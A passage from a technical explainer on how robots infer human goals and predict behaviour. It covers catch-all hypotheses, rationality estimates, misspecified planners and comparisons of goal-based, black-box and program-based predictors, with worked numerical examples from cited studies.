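From cell 2, she has to step left or right to reach any of the three goals. Whichever she wants, waiting leaves her one step further away than the best action would, so waiting has a probability of 0.245 under all three goals. When she waits, Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by 0.245 and then divides by the total, which is also 0.245, so the probabilities stay the same. However long she stands there, the robot assigns a 94% probability to her wanting the printer and a 63% probability to her stepping left next.

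The division hides how poorly the model fits her behaviour. If the robot's model is right, the chance of eleven waits in a row is 0.245^11, or about one in five million. Any particular series of eleven actions is improbable, though, so the robot needs another probability to compare this with. One solution is to add a catch-all hypothesis that she acts at random, choosing each of the three actions with probability 1/3. Under this hypothesis, the chance of eleven waits is about one in 177,000, which is 30 times as high.

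Suppose the catch-all starts with a probability of 0.05 and the three goals share the other 0.95 equally. After she takes two steps left, the catch-all's probability falls to 0.04. Each wait then multiplies its odds relative to the listed goals by 0.333 / 0.245 = 1.36. The table compares this with the case where the designer instead adds cell 2 to the list as a fourth goal, with all four equally likely at the start.

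| Waits at cell 2 | Printer, original list | Catch-all, if added | Cell 2, if added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.94 | 0.53 | over 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |

The catch-all takes eleven waits to overtake the other hypotheses, whereas the right goal needs only one. Even then, its forecast is poor, because it never gives more than a one-third chance that she will wait, although she waits every time. With the catch-all, the robot stops expecting her at the printer but doesn't learn what to expect instead.

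The catch-all overtakes sooner when its starting probability is larger. It takes six waits with 0.2 and sixteen with 0.01. However, starting at 0.2 makes the forecast slightly vaguer for somebody who does want the printer. After that person takes two steps left, the predicted chance of a third is 0.59 instead of 0.63.

The value of β matters too. With β = 3, waiting has a probability of only 0.05 under each listed goal, and a catch-all that starts at 0.05 overtakes them after three waits. Modelling people as making few mistakes can let a robot detect a missing goal quickly, but the robot may also react when somebody has just paused to read a message.

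A language model can write a catch-all hypothesis along with the other candidates. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about which restaurant a simulated diner prefers, including one that the diner chooses at random. The diner walks past a Chinese restaurant until a Japanese one comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the program gave a 48% probability to the hypothesis that the diner likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. When it was open, that probability dropped to 0.3%, while the combined probability of random choice and two other hypotheses without a firm ranking rose from 15% to 42%. The diner followed a script, so this tests the reasoning, not how often people's real goals are missing from such a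 list.

### How long should the list be?

The corridor has only seven cells, so the designer could list them all as candidate goals. The right goal would then be on the list whichever cell she was heading for. But after her two steps left, the robot would give the printer and cell 2 a probability of 0.41 each. If she did want the printer, the robot with the short list would have reached that conclusion sooner, because its designer had already ruled out cell 2.

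The longer list makes little difference in this example. After three waits, the robot gives cell 2 a probability of 0.90, almost as high as with four goals, and it has to plan for seven goals instead of three. In a larger building, as the earlier counts showed, the extra planning would be a bigger burden than the extra examples. The designer can limit the loss of confidence by giving unlikely cells a low starting probability, but then the robot needs more waits to recognise the person who has come to make a call.

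Making every cell a candidate goal still leaves out goals that aren't places. Fisac and colleagues mention people who pace while on the phone or search for something they have misplaced. A robot with a goal for every cell would try to treat each of their turns as part of a walk to one of those cells.

A longer list of candidates can make a missing goal harder to notice. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that with more hypotheses, one is more likely to fit a person's latest action fairly well, and the robot then treats the remaining mismatch as noise. Each action may fit some hypothesis even though no single hypothesis fits them all, so the robot needs more observations, and more varied ones, to discover the problem. Bobu and colleagues also warn against adding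 hypotheses until the data fit, because the new ones may fit only the most recent observations.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

Acting at random is the same as having β = 0, so a robot that estimates β along with the goal already has a catch-all, as long as it considers values near zero. In the corridor example, suppose the robot considers only β = 0 and β = 1, and gives β = 0 a starting probability of 0.05. As she waits, β = 0 becomes more probable, just as the catch-all did. If β is 0, her actions give no evidence about her goal, so the probabilities of the three goals move back towards their starting value of one third. The printer's probability falls from 0.92 when she stops to 0.62 after eleven waits and 0.37 after twenty.

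Bobu and colleagues use this to decide when a robot should report that none of its candidates fits a person's behaviour well. Their robot arm learns from a person's demonstrations how to move cups from a shelf to a table. It can represent three preferences: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Its candidates are many combinations of weights on these preferences, each paired with several values of β. The researchers compared three demonstrations.

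- In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the robot found the right weights and a high β.
- In a real person's less precise demonstration of the same thing, it found the right weights but a lower β.
- In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot could not represent, the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights, with the lowest values of β.

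The second and third cases suggest a way to distinguish a clumsy person from a missing goal, because one set of weights still stood out with the clumsy person and none did with the missing goal. Bobu and colleagues have the robot flag a possible missing goal when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights. The robot can then stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task.

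Because β depends on the units of the rewards, as it did in the corridor, the researchers also fix the overall size of each set of weights. Otherwise, a low β could just reflect large weights.

Bobu and colleagues used the idea to infer what a robot should do, while Fisac and colleagues tested it for forecasting, on the recorded paths of 16 people. Each person walked to two goals on the robot's list, then back to the starting point, which was not on the list. The researchers replayed the paths while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared a drone that estimated β with two that used fixed values, one very low and one high.

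On the last leg, the walkers' movements appeared irrational under the drone's model, and its forecasts spread out. All three drones kept a similar distance from people, so estimating β did not make the flights measurably safer in this test, but it did make them several seconds faster than flights with either fixed value. The safety benefit appeared in the test of the coffee-spill example.

Later work, including the system by Lu and colleagues described earlier, still uses the method. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), the designer sets the minimum value of β based on how wide a range of actions the robot should guard against when its model fits badly.

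The robot can't tell from a low β what is wrong with its model. To predict the person better, it has to find a better explanation of her behaviour, for example by asking her or by using a language model to generate new candidate goals.

### When people change their minds

A person may also abandon one listed goal for another. The calculations so far assume that she keeps the same goal, which makes the robot slow to notice a change. Suppose a long corridor has the printer at one end and the lift at the other, and the robot considers only these two goals, with β = 1. She takes ten steps towards the printer, remembers a meeting and turns round. Each step towards the printer multiplied its odds by 7.4, and each step back divides them by the same factor. She has to take ten steps back before the robot considers the lift as likely as the printer.

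The usual solution, as in the changing-goals model described earlier, is to let her choose again before each step. If she does so with probability ε, the robot replaces each goal's probability with

(1 − ε) × current P(g) + ε × starting P(g)

before it applies Bayes' rule to her next action. With ε = 0.1 and two equally likely goals, neither goal's probability can fall below 0.05 at this stage, however long she has been walking. When she turns round, the lift's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.31 after one step and 0.78 after two.

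This makes predictions only slightly worse when she doesn't change her mind. Even after she has walked a long way towards the printer, the robot puts the chance of another step that way at 0.63, compared with nearly 0.67 for a robot that assumes her goal is fixed. When people do change their minds, the gain can be large, as it was in simulations by Yin and colleagues.

The robot's estimate of β needs similar treatment. Suppose somebody stands still for twenty moments, as in the table, and then sets off towards a distant printer. If the robot assumes that she is either random for the whole walk or not random at all, she has to take five steps towards the printer before the listed goals become more probable than the catch-all again. Fisac and colleagues avoid this delay by moving the probabilities of the different values of β slightly closer together between observations, so that older actions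 count for less.

Allowing for changes of goal also makes it easier for the robot to account for behaviour whose true goal is missing from its candidates. If she paces up and down during her phone call, a robot that expects frequent changes can interpret every turn as a new decision, first to go to the printer and then to the lift. A small ε makes a long series of such decisions improbable, so the robot will come to favour a low β instead. But it also makes the robot slower to recognise that somebody's goal has changed because they remembered a meeting.

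## What if people do not pursue goals as the model assumes?

Suppose a woman walks round the right side of her kitchen table every morning to reach the coffee machine, although the left route is two steps shorter. The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes, but it treats each one as independent of those before it. With β = 1 and the route values from the first kitchen example, 6 for left and 4 for right, it gives a 0.88 chance that she goes left. If the robot is certain that she wants coffee, it will still predict left with probability 0.88 after a hundred mornings on which she went right.

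A robot that is unsure of her goal can make a worse mistake. Suppose it sees only her first few steps, and the sink is two steps closer by the right-hand route. Each morning she takes that route, the robot multiplies the odds that she is heading for the sink rather than the coffee machine by 7.4, and within a week it is sure that she comes in for water.

This time her true goal is on the robot's list, but the fault is in the planner. The robot sees only her actions, which the goal and the planner produce together.

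### One policy, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that actions alone can't separate the two. They treat a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. At least four combinations fit a woman who walks straight to the coffee machine:

- She wants coffee and plans well.
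- She wants to stay away from coffee and plans as badly as possible, so she always picks the action that is worst by her own lights.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these steps whatever the reward is.
- She wants to take each of these steps for its own sake, and her planner looks only one step ahead.

We cannot rule out any goal from a person's behaviour without assuming something about how she plans, because a planner that ignores the reward could produce the same behaviour under any reward function.

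Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, as Mindermann and Armstrong show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces her policy, so no pair that explains her behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. A program can build "she wants nothing" or "she wants each step for its own sake" from the policy with a few extra instructions, so these are among the shortest explanations available. Changing "wants coffee, plans well" to "hates coffee, plans terribly" adds only two minus signs to the program.

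The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character long. The proof assumes a language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the policy, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to state the size of this bias for each product. People's judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures and with the wording of the question. Mindermann and Armstrong support the conjecture with examples but do not prove it.

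The theorem matters less for prediction than it may seem. It concerns an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, and Mindermann and Armstrong point out that such an observer can predict the person perfectly. The coffee-hater who plans terribly also behaves exactly like the coffee-lover who plans well in every kitchen, because the reversed preference and the reversed planning cancel out. The difference matters when an assistant has to decide whether to bring her a cup, but not when a robot only has to keep out of her way.

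Forecasting becomes difficult when the robot has seen only part of a person's policy, because explanations that fit everything she has done so far can imply different next actions. The explanation that she wants each step for its own sake is equivalent to a table of her habits, so it gives no useful prediction once somebody blocks her route.

More plausible explanations can conflict too. Suppose she is two steps from a vending machine and six steps from a canteen, and she always uses the machine. She may be patient and like the two equally, or she may be impatient and like the canteen twice as much as the machine. The table gives the discounted value of each option, with the machine's reward fixed at 1.

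| Explanation | Machine, 2 steps away | Canteen, 6 steps away | Canteen, 3 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (γ = 0.95), canteen worth 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Impatient (γ = 0.8), canteen worth 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.02 |

Both explanations predict that she will go to the machine while the canteen is six steps away. If somebody unlocks a door that brings the canteen within three steps, the patient woman still goes to the machine, but the impatient one goes to the canteen. If she is impatient, a robot that assumed γ = 0.95 would have wrongly inferred from consistent data that she doesn't particularly like the canteen, and its forecast would fail once the door opened. Watching her choose at several distances would distinguish these two explanations, but it would never distinguish the coffee-lover from the coffee-hater.

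### How much description can a planner take?

A goal is a much shorter description than a policy only if the robot already knows the planner. If the robot also has to learn the planner, the bits needed to specify it add to the length of the description.

Suppose she has local quirks. In some cells she always takes a particular action other than the best one, perhaps because she once slipped there. The robot has to learn both the cells and the actions. The same bound (10% error, 95% confidence) gives these numbers for the 10 by 10 grid.

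| What the robot must learn besides one of 100 goals | Extra bits | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 76 |
| Which of three planners she uses | 1.6 | 87 |
| Quirks in 5 of the 100 cells | 34 | 312 |
| Quirks in 20 of the 100 cells | 101 | 773 |
| A possible quirk in every cell | 200 | 1,416 |

A planner with a possible quirk in every cell can produce any policy, so the bound in the last row is the same as the bound for learning the policy without assuming any goals.

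Making the planner more flexible can lead to the same point by accident. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so a person can be careful in some states and careless in others. The robot has to learn two numbers if β(s) depends only on whether the room is crowded, but a hundred if every cell has its own β.

The saving in bits therefore depends on whether people's errors have a few general causes or many local ones. Impatience takes few bits to describe, because one number accounts for its effects everywhere. A bias that is stronger for chocolate than for wine, for unknown reasons, takes more. Psychologists have catalogued plenty of both kinds, but nobody seems to have counted how many bits it takes to describe an ordinary person's errors in a setting like a kitchen or a road.

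### What does a slightly wrong planner cost?

No planner a designer writes down will be exactly right, so it matters how fast errors in the inferred reward grow as the planner gets worse. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. It describes a reward by a list of numbers, θ, such as the value of reaching each object. An observer with a slightly wrong planner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under that planner. The paper measures the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

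The pessimistic result holds for any problem with a continuous range of actions. For any set of demonstrations and any allowed error in the planner, however small, there is a possible person whose policy is within that error of the assumed policy in every state, but whose true θ differs from the inferred θ by a squared distance of more than half the largest that the problem permits.

The proof constructs a person with a very strange preference. Suppose the robot sees a woman turn a tap to an angle of 37.2 degrees, and that people who dislike hot water, and only they, very strongly prefer angles extremely close to 37.2. The range is so narrow that the preference hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it makes this one observation overwhelming evidence that she dislikes hot water. A robot that doesn't know about the preference draws a different conclusion. Hong and colleagues consider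 this unlikely in practice, since the preference has to match the exact data that the robot happens to collect.

The optimistic result rules such people out by assumption. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward for coffee has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Then, on average over possible sets of demonstrations,

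squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed policies,

where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits. If the designer halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error halves too. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a simple navigation problem can break the assumption.

They also work out limits on the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these limits are very loose. If a person discounts by 0.98 per step and the robot assumes 0.99, with four actions and rewards no larger than 1, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 400, which rules out almost nothing.

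The experiments are more informative. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward and a larger one beyond squares of lava, while either underestimating the chance of slipping or caring too little about the future. In a second test, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, then moved the assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, and no small error in the planner produced a wildly wrong answer. However, the policy represented an average of ten people rather than one person, and the reward was a single number.

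Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the assumed model of behaviour leave an observer's conclusion intact, given unlimited data. If the model assumes that people make no mistakes, any error in it can make the conclusion wrong. With the Boltzmann model, the observer can still identify the best policies as long as the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one, whatever the exact probabilities are. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the parameter β.

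A wrong β is harmless when the robot can infer the size of the rewards. If it assumes half the true β, it infers rewards twice as large and makes the same forecasts. With a candidate set, the designer has already fixed the size of each reward, so the robot can't compensate in this way. This is why a wrong β made the forecasts worse in the simulations by Yin and colleagues.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the largest possible difference. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5, which makes the two rewards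 almost unrelated. An arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a distance of nearly 1.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues' optimistic result. They argue that distance between lists of numbers is a poor measure because two rewards with tiny values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They add that the result requires data to single out one best reward, which rarely happens, and that nobody has established how often its curvature assumption holds.

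Much of this disagreement does not matter for forecasting. A woman who barely prefers coffee to water and one who barely prefers water to coffee have opposite rankings but behave almost identically, so a robot that confuses them still predicts well until something in the kitchen magnifies the difference. The worst cases also cover every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate give an example in which restricting the set helps. If the person is rewarded for only one move, such as arriving at the coffee machine, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm. The three goals in the kitchen are of this type, but the woman with the canteen and the vending machine had two rewards to trade off.

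In the corridor example, we can check by hand that the short list is robust. A step right cancels the effect of a step left on the odds of the printer against the lift. Over a long enough walk between the two, the robot will therefore favour the printer if the woman steps left more often than right, however wrong its β is and whatever causes her mistakes. It may still predict each step poorly.

This protection depends on having the true goal on the list. Skalse and Abate show that a learner who allows every possible reward function, rather than a restricted list, can't be sure of finding the best policy for an altered floor plan, even with the correct planner and unlimited data from the original.

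### Options that she never considered

The robot can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

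The robot will correctly predict that she buys the same packet next week. But its prediction will be wrong when the shop moves the cheap packet to eye level, for much the same reason it was wrong when the canteen door opened.

Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulated grids with lava, where a person showed a robot the best route she had thought of. The damage depended on how the robot's list of the routes she had considered differed from the actual list.

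When both lists included the best route, the robot became overconfident about what she wanted if its list was too short and underconfident if its list was too long. These errors were equal and opposite, so their effects average to zero if each is equally likely.

The harm was greatest when the person had overlooked the best route and the robot had overlooked some of the routes she did consider. Her choice could then be the worst on the robot's list. In one case she took a long route through lava because her only alternative was slightly worse, and the robot inferred that she liked both long walks and lava. The average loss in this group was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included every route she considered. A few extreme cases account for most of the difference.

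Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list of options. A longer list makes the lava error less likely, but it wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long.

### Learning how people err

If designers can't write down the right planner, a machine may be able to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) starts with tasks in which the observer already knows what the person wants. A neural network can use these known rewards and the person's behaviour to learn the planner that connects them. The researchers then hold the planner fixed and search for the reward that best explains the person's behaviour in a new task. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem does not apply here because the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone lacks.

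The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. Some planned only a short way ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some over- or underestimated the chance of slipping. The network learned from 7,000 complete policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A robot that acted on the inferred rewards earned 90% of the maximum reward on average. Assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour instead gave 80%, and assuming perfect behaviour gave 67%.

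The network was itself an imperfect planner, however, and its planning errors lost roughly as much reward as learning the biases gained. For a demonstrator who made no mistakes, the learned planner recovered 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact planner. The data are a more serious obstacle, because no household will supply 7,000 complete policies, each specifying what a person would do from every square and labelled with what she wanted.

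*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner. Its network takes recordings of behaviour and predicts the reward of any given state. It learns from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so the behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt to reach the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the recordings only showed an arm reaching towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The method also came close to a perfect score on the benchmark by Shah and colleagues.

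The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. The robot could learn simple reaching tasks from less data. With misleading demonstrations, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 80 tasks and 1,000 labelled states per task, and to 0.50 with 100 labelled states per task. For picking and placing, the smallest of these datasets gave a score of 0.02. The people the robot meets must also behave like those in the training data. If they start making a new kind of mistake, somebody has to collect new examples.

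A forecaster needs to know both what people want and how they will pursue it, and the method infers only the first. It can reveal that the woman wants coffee, but it can't predict that she will go round the right-hand side of the table, because it doesn't return a planner.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, deal with exactly that habit. They apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies rather than to single actions or routes:

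P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that a person can expect from following policy π. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but each person has one policy and sticks to it. Her past actions are therefore evidence about her next one, even when her goal was never in doubt.

A simplified version of the kitchen example has only two policies, "usually left" and "usually right". Under each, she goes the named way nine mornings out of ten. Their average values per morning are 5.8 and 4.2, so with β = 1 the robot initially assigns "usually right" a probability of 0.17. Its forecast that she will go right on the first morning is 0.23. This rises to 0.62 after she goes right once, and to 0.90 after she does so four mornings in a row. The ordinary Boltzmann model's forecast would have stayed at 0.12.

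Real policies are far too numerous to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with neural networks.

1. Train a network that takes a situation and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list of random numbers acts as a different simulated person. The training favours policies that earn high rewards and differ from one another.

2. Simulate thousands of games by these people.

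3. Train another network on the games to predict a player's next action from the present situation and everything that player has done so far.

This requires no human data, but it does require a simulator and a known reward. The researchers tested it on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although behaviour cloning had been trained on many other people's games and the new model could adapt only to the current player's actions in a game lasting less than three minutes.

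The method still assumes that people are fairly good at what they do, because it gives very bad policies almost no prior probability. It also depends on a simple reward. Laidlaw and Dragan note that if the reward is unknown and a large, flexible model has to learn it, the method becomes imitation learning and loses the advantage of needing less data.

### Do people have utility functions at all?

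All these repairs still assume that some utility function lies behind what a person does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) grants that this assumption has been "wildly successful" in economics and several other fields, but argues that it often misdescribes people, for reasons that go beyond the familiar biases.

A person may have no settled preference between two options. Suppose she can't decide between a job near her parents and a more interesting one abroad. If the two had equal utility, a small pay rise for either would make her prefer it. But many people in this position would stay undecided even after the pay rise, because the jobs are hard to compare rather than equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each job a single number.

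Some wants extend over time. A woman who wants exactly one coffee in the morning values reaching the coffee machine only if she hasn't already been there. A reward defined on single steps can represent this only if the state records her earlier visits.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. If so, the robot may be trying to infer a goal that won't exist until she opens the refrigerator and thinks about lunch.

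Each objection has a technical remedy. Researchers can give an option a range of utilities or several separate scores, and can write rewards that depend on a sequence of events. But these remedies make the model longer, and researchers used goals to keep it short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to treat people as "resource-rational", meaning that they make good use of limited time and attention. This could explain many biases with one principle and so keep the planner short. The plan search algorithm described earlier, which assumes that people plan only a little way ahead, is a modest example. Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that anyone can carry out the idea in full, because it would require describing the environments in which human habits of thought made good use of limited time and attention.

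A forecaster can reply more simply that a false model can predict well. An appendix by Shah and colleagues contains an example. Besides measuring how much reward each method recovered, they moved the walls of the grids and tested how often the method predicted the demonstrator's next action. The table gives the results for the demonstrator who made no mistakes.

| Method | Share of reward recovered | Actions predicted on altered grids |
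|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect behaviour | 87% | 61% |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 89% | 64% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

The method that made the best forecasts, including for the biased demonstrators, learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. This is probably for the same reason that underlies Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. Without a starting assumption, the network could store the goals in any code, for example with the signs reversed, as long as its planner could decode them. An assistant that mistook the encoded goals for the demonstrator's actual wishes would have served the demonstrator very badly.

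These forecasts were based on thousands of policies, and the altered grids were similar in kind to the old ones. In Overcooked, by contrast, the ordinary Boltzmann model had the correct reward, since the players are known to want to deliver soup, but its forecasts were no better than chance because its planner didn't fit the way people play.

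## Which approach predicts people better in tests?

Behaviour cloning predicted people better than the ordinary Boltzmann model in Overcooked after training on many other people's games, but a robot doesn't always have that much data.

The amount of data affects which approach predicts better. Suppose a woman goes round the left side of her kitchen table on 80% of mornings, and a robot using her goal and a planner predicts 88%. If the planner can't adapt to her, the forecast stays 8 percentage points too high however long the robot watches. A habit table instead predicts using the share of mornings she has gone left so far. After n mornings, this share is typically off by √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which falls to 0.08 after 25. If the goal-based forecast were off by only 2 points, the habit table would need 400 mornings to match that accuracy.

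The habit table needs that many observations of every situation it covers, so in a large or changing environment it may never catch up. Researchers have compared the two approaches in driving, in simulated homes and in choices between lotteries, and which one predicts better varies.

### Overtaking a simulated driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), compares the approaches as the amount of data grows. In its simulation, a robot car starts behind another car and earns reward mainly for making progress. The robot car does best by edging forward and making the other driver move over, so it has to predict how the driver will react.

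The driver was a program that planned five steps ahead. It traded off keeping away from the other car, staying in the middle of its lane, making progress, driving smoothly and staying on the road. The goal-based predictor was given these five features and the driver's planning method, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight the driver put on each feature. The researchers compared it with a "black box" neural network that learned to predict the driver's actions without modelling the driver's goals. The robot then planned its own driving around the predictions, and the researchers measured how much reward it received.

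With the correct features and planner, the goal-based robot earned the most reward and needed about a hundredth as much data as the black-box robot. The black-box robot never learned to overtake when it was trained on recordings of the driver reacting to other cars. It came close to the goal-based robot's performance only when it alternated between driving and retraining, so that it learned from the driver's reactions to its own manoeuvres.

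The researchers then changed the driver in seven ways without telling the goal-based predictor.

| Change to the driver | Which robot earned more |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots | Goal-based |
| Swerves away early if the robot turns towards its lane | Goal-based |
| Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Goal-based |
| Can accelerate and turn only half as hard | Goal-based |
| Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Black box, after about 900 samples |
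| Plans one moment ahead instead of five | Black box, after about 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops dead if a car comes close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

With the short-sighted driver, the goal-based robot learned to change lanes safely after about 250 samples, while the black-box robot was still hitting the other car. More data didn't help the goal-based robot, because no set of weights could make its assumed planner short-sighted. By 2,500 samples, the black-box robot had learned that it could make this driver move over without fully changing lanes.

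Choudhury and colleagues also tested predictors trained on the original driver on each altered driver, without retraining. The goal-based robot did better with all seven, including the driver who panics. A black box trained on one driver can therefore do worse than the goal-based robot with a new driver, even if it would outperform it after retraining.

A revised version of *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, published in 2020, used a different task, in which the robot had to merge in front of the other car. This time the black box never surpassed the goal-based predictor, even when the goal-based predictor's assumptions were wrong.

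Part of the reason was that the black-box robot didn't collect the data it needed. Its initial model predicted that drivers wouldn't make room, so it always merged behind them and never got data on drivers making room. It matched the goal-based robot only when the researchers supplied examples of successful merges, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. To produce these examples, the researchers had to know in advance how the driver would react.

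The other reason is that an error in the forecast happened to offset a flaw in the robot's planning. One altered driver was aggressive and tried to stay in front. The goal-based predictor wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a good deal, so the robot merged in front. With a correct forecast, the robot would have stayed behind, because it planned only a short way ahead and didn't account for the later benefit of merging.

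This result makes reward a doubtful measure of how well a robot predicts people. The researchers expect a black-box model to do best in most tasks, given enough of the right data. All the drivers were programs, so the crossing points of 500 and 900 samples are weak evidence of how much data a robot would need with real drivers.

### Short programs instead of goals

Jha and colleagues tested their alternative to both approaches, called ROTE, on recordings of people. It works as follows.

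1. Show a language model what the person has done so far, and ask it for many short Python programs that would behave the same way.

2. Use Bayes' rule to weight the programs. Each program predicts one action at each step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the small remainder ε.

3. Run the most probable programs from the present situation and average their predictions.

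A program might be "go left until you hit a wall, then go right until you hit a wall". So ROTE has a set of candidates, but they are policies instead of goals. The earlier counting argument implies that any short list of candidates reduces the data needed, whatever the candidates are.

The main tests took place on a 10 by 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the edge of the grid or carrying a green block to a corner, and recorded programs that followed them. They also asked ten people to act out each script in their own way for 30 steps. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a game and predicted the next five actions. ROTE received the same 20 steps.

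It was tested against three other methods. The first was a behaviour-cloning network trained on about 45,000 steps taken by the scripted programs. The second was AutoToM, described earlier, which uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs and inferred what the player wanted. The third was a language model that simply predicted the next action from a description of the game.

The researchers also used a household simulator in which language-model agents did chores such as finding a plate and washing it. The predictor had to pick which of 19 types of action the agent would take next. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached with any of three language models.

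| Method | Scripted programs, several actions ahead | People acting out scripts, several actions ahead | Household agents, next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Language model alone | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Guessing at random | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

ROTE also predicted people significantly better than behaviour cloning did, both for the next action and for several actions ahead. It predicted the next action about as accurately as the 25 human predictors did, although they had seen three example games first.

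The test with people favours ROTE because the people were following scripts, which are what ROTE looks for. Somebody moving in an L-shape because an experimenter asked her to isn't trying to reach anything, so a list of places she might want to reach is little use. AutoToM's scores are also weak evidence against predicting behaviour from goals. It did no better than guessing at predicting people and household agents, and with two of the three language models it got every prediction wrong in all three tests. But the models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, and may have been too small to carry out AutoToM's steps.

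ROTE takes longer than behaviour cloning to predict a single action because the language model first has to write the programs. Predicting further ahead then only requires running them. AutoToM and the language model alone have to generate new text for every step, so the time they need grows far faster with the number of predictions than ROTE's does.

The programs also carried over to new surroundings. The researchers gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted program's behaviour, moved the scripted program to a different grid and used ROTE to predict its next ten actions. ROTE was less accurate than on the original grid but still more accurate than every rival. An instruction such as "follow the wall clockwise" applies wherever there are walls, whereas a table of habits for particular cells would be useless on a new grid. Descriptions other than goals can therefore also predict behaviour in a new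 setting.

Whether a program would have handled the blocked corridor depends on its instructions. "Walk left until you reach the printer" would fail at the boxes. But several of the ten scripts had the player find the shortest path to a block, so they contained both a goal and a planner.

### Choosing between lotteries

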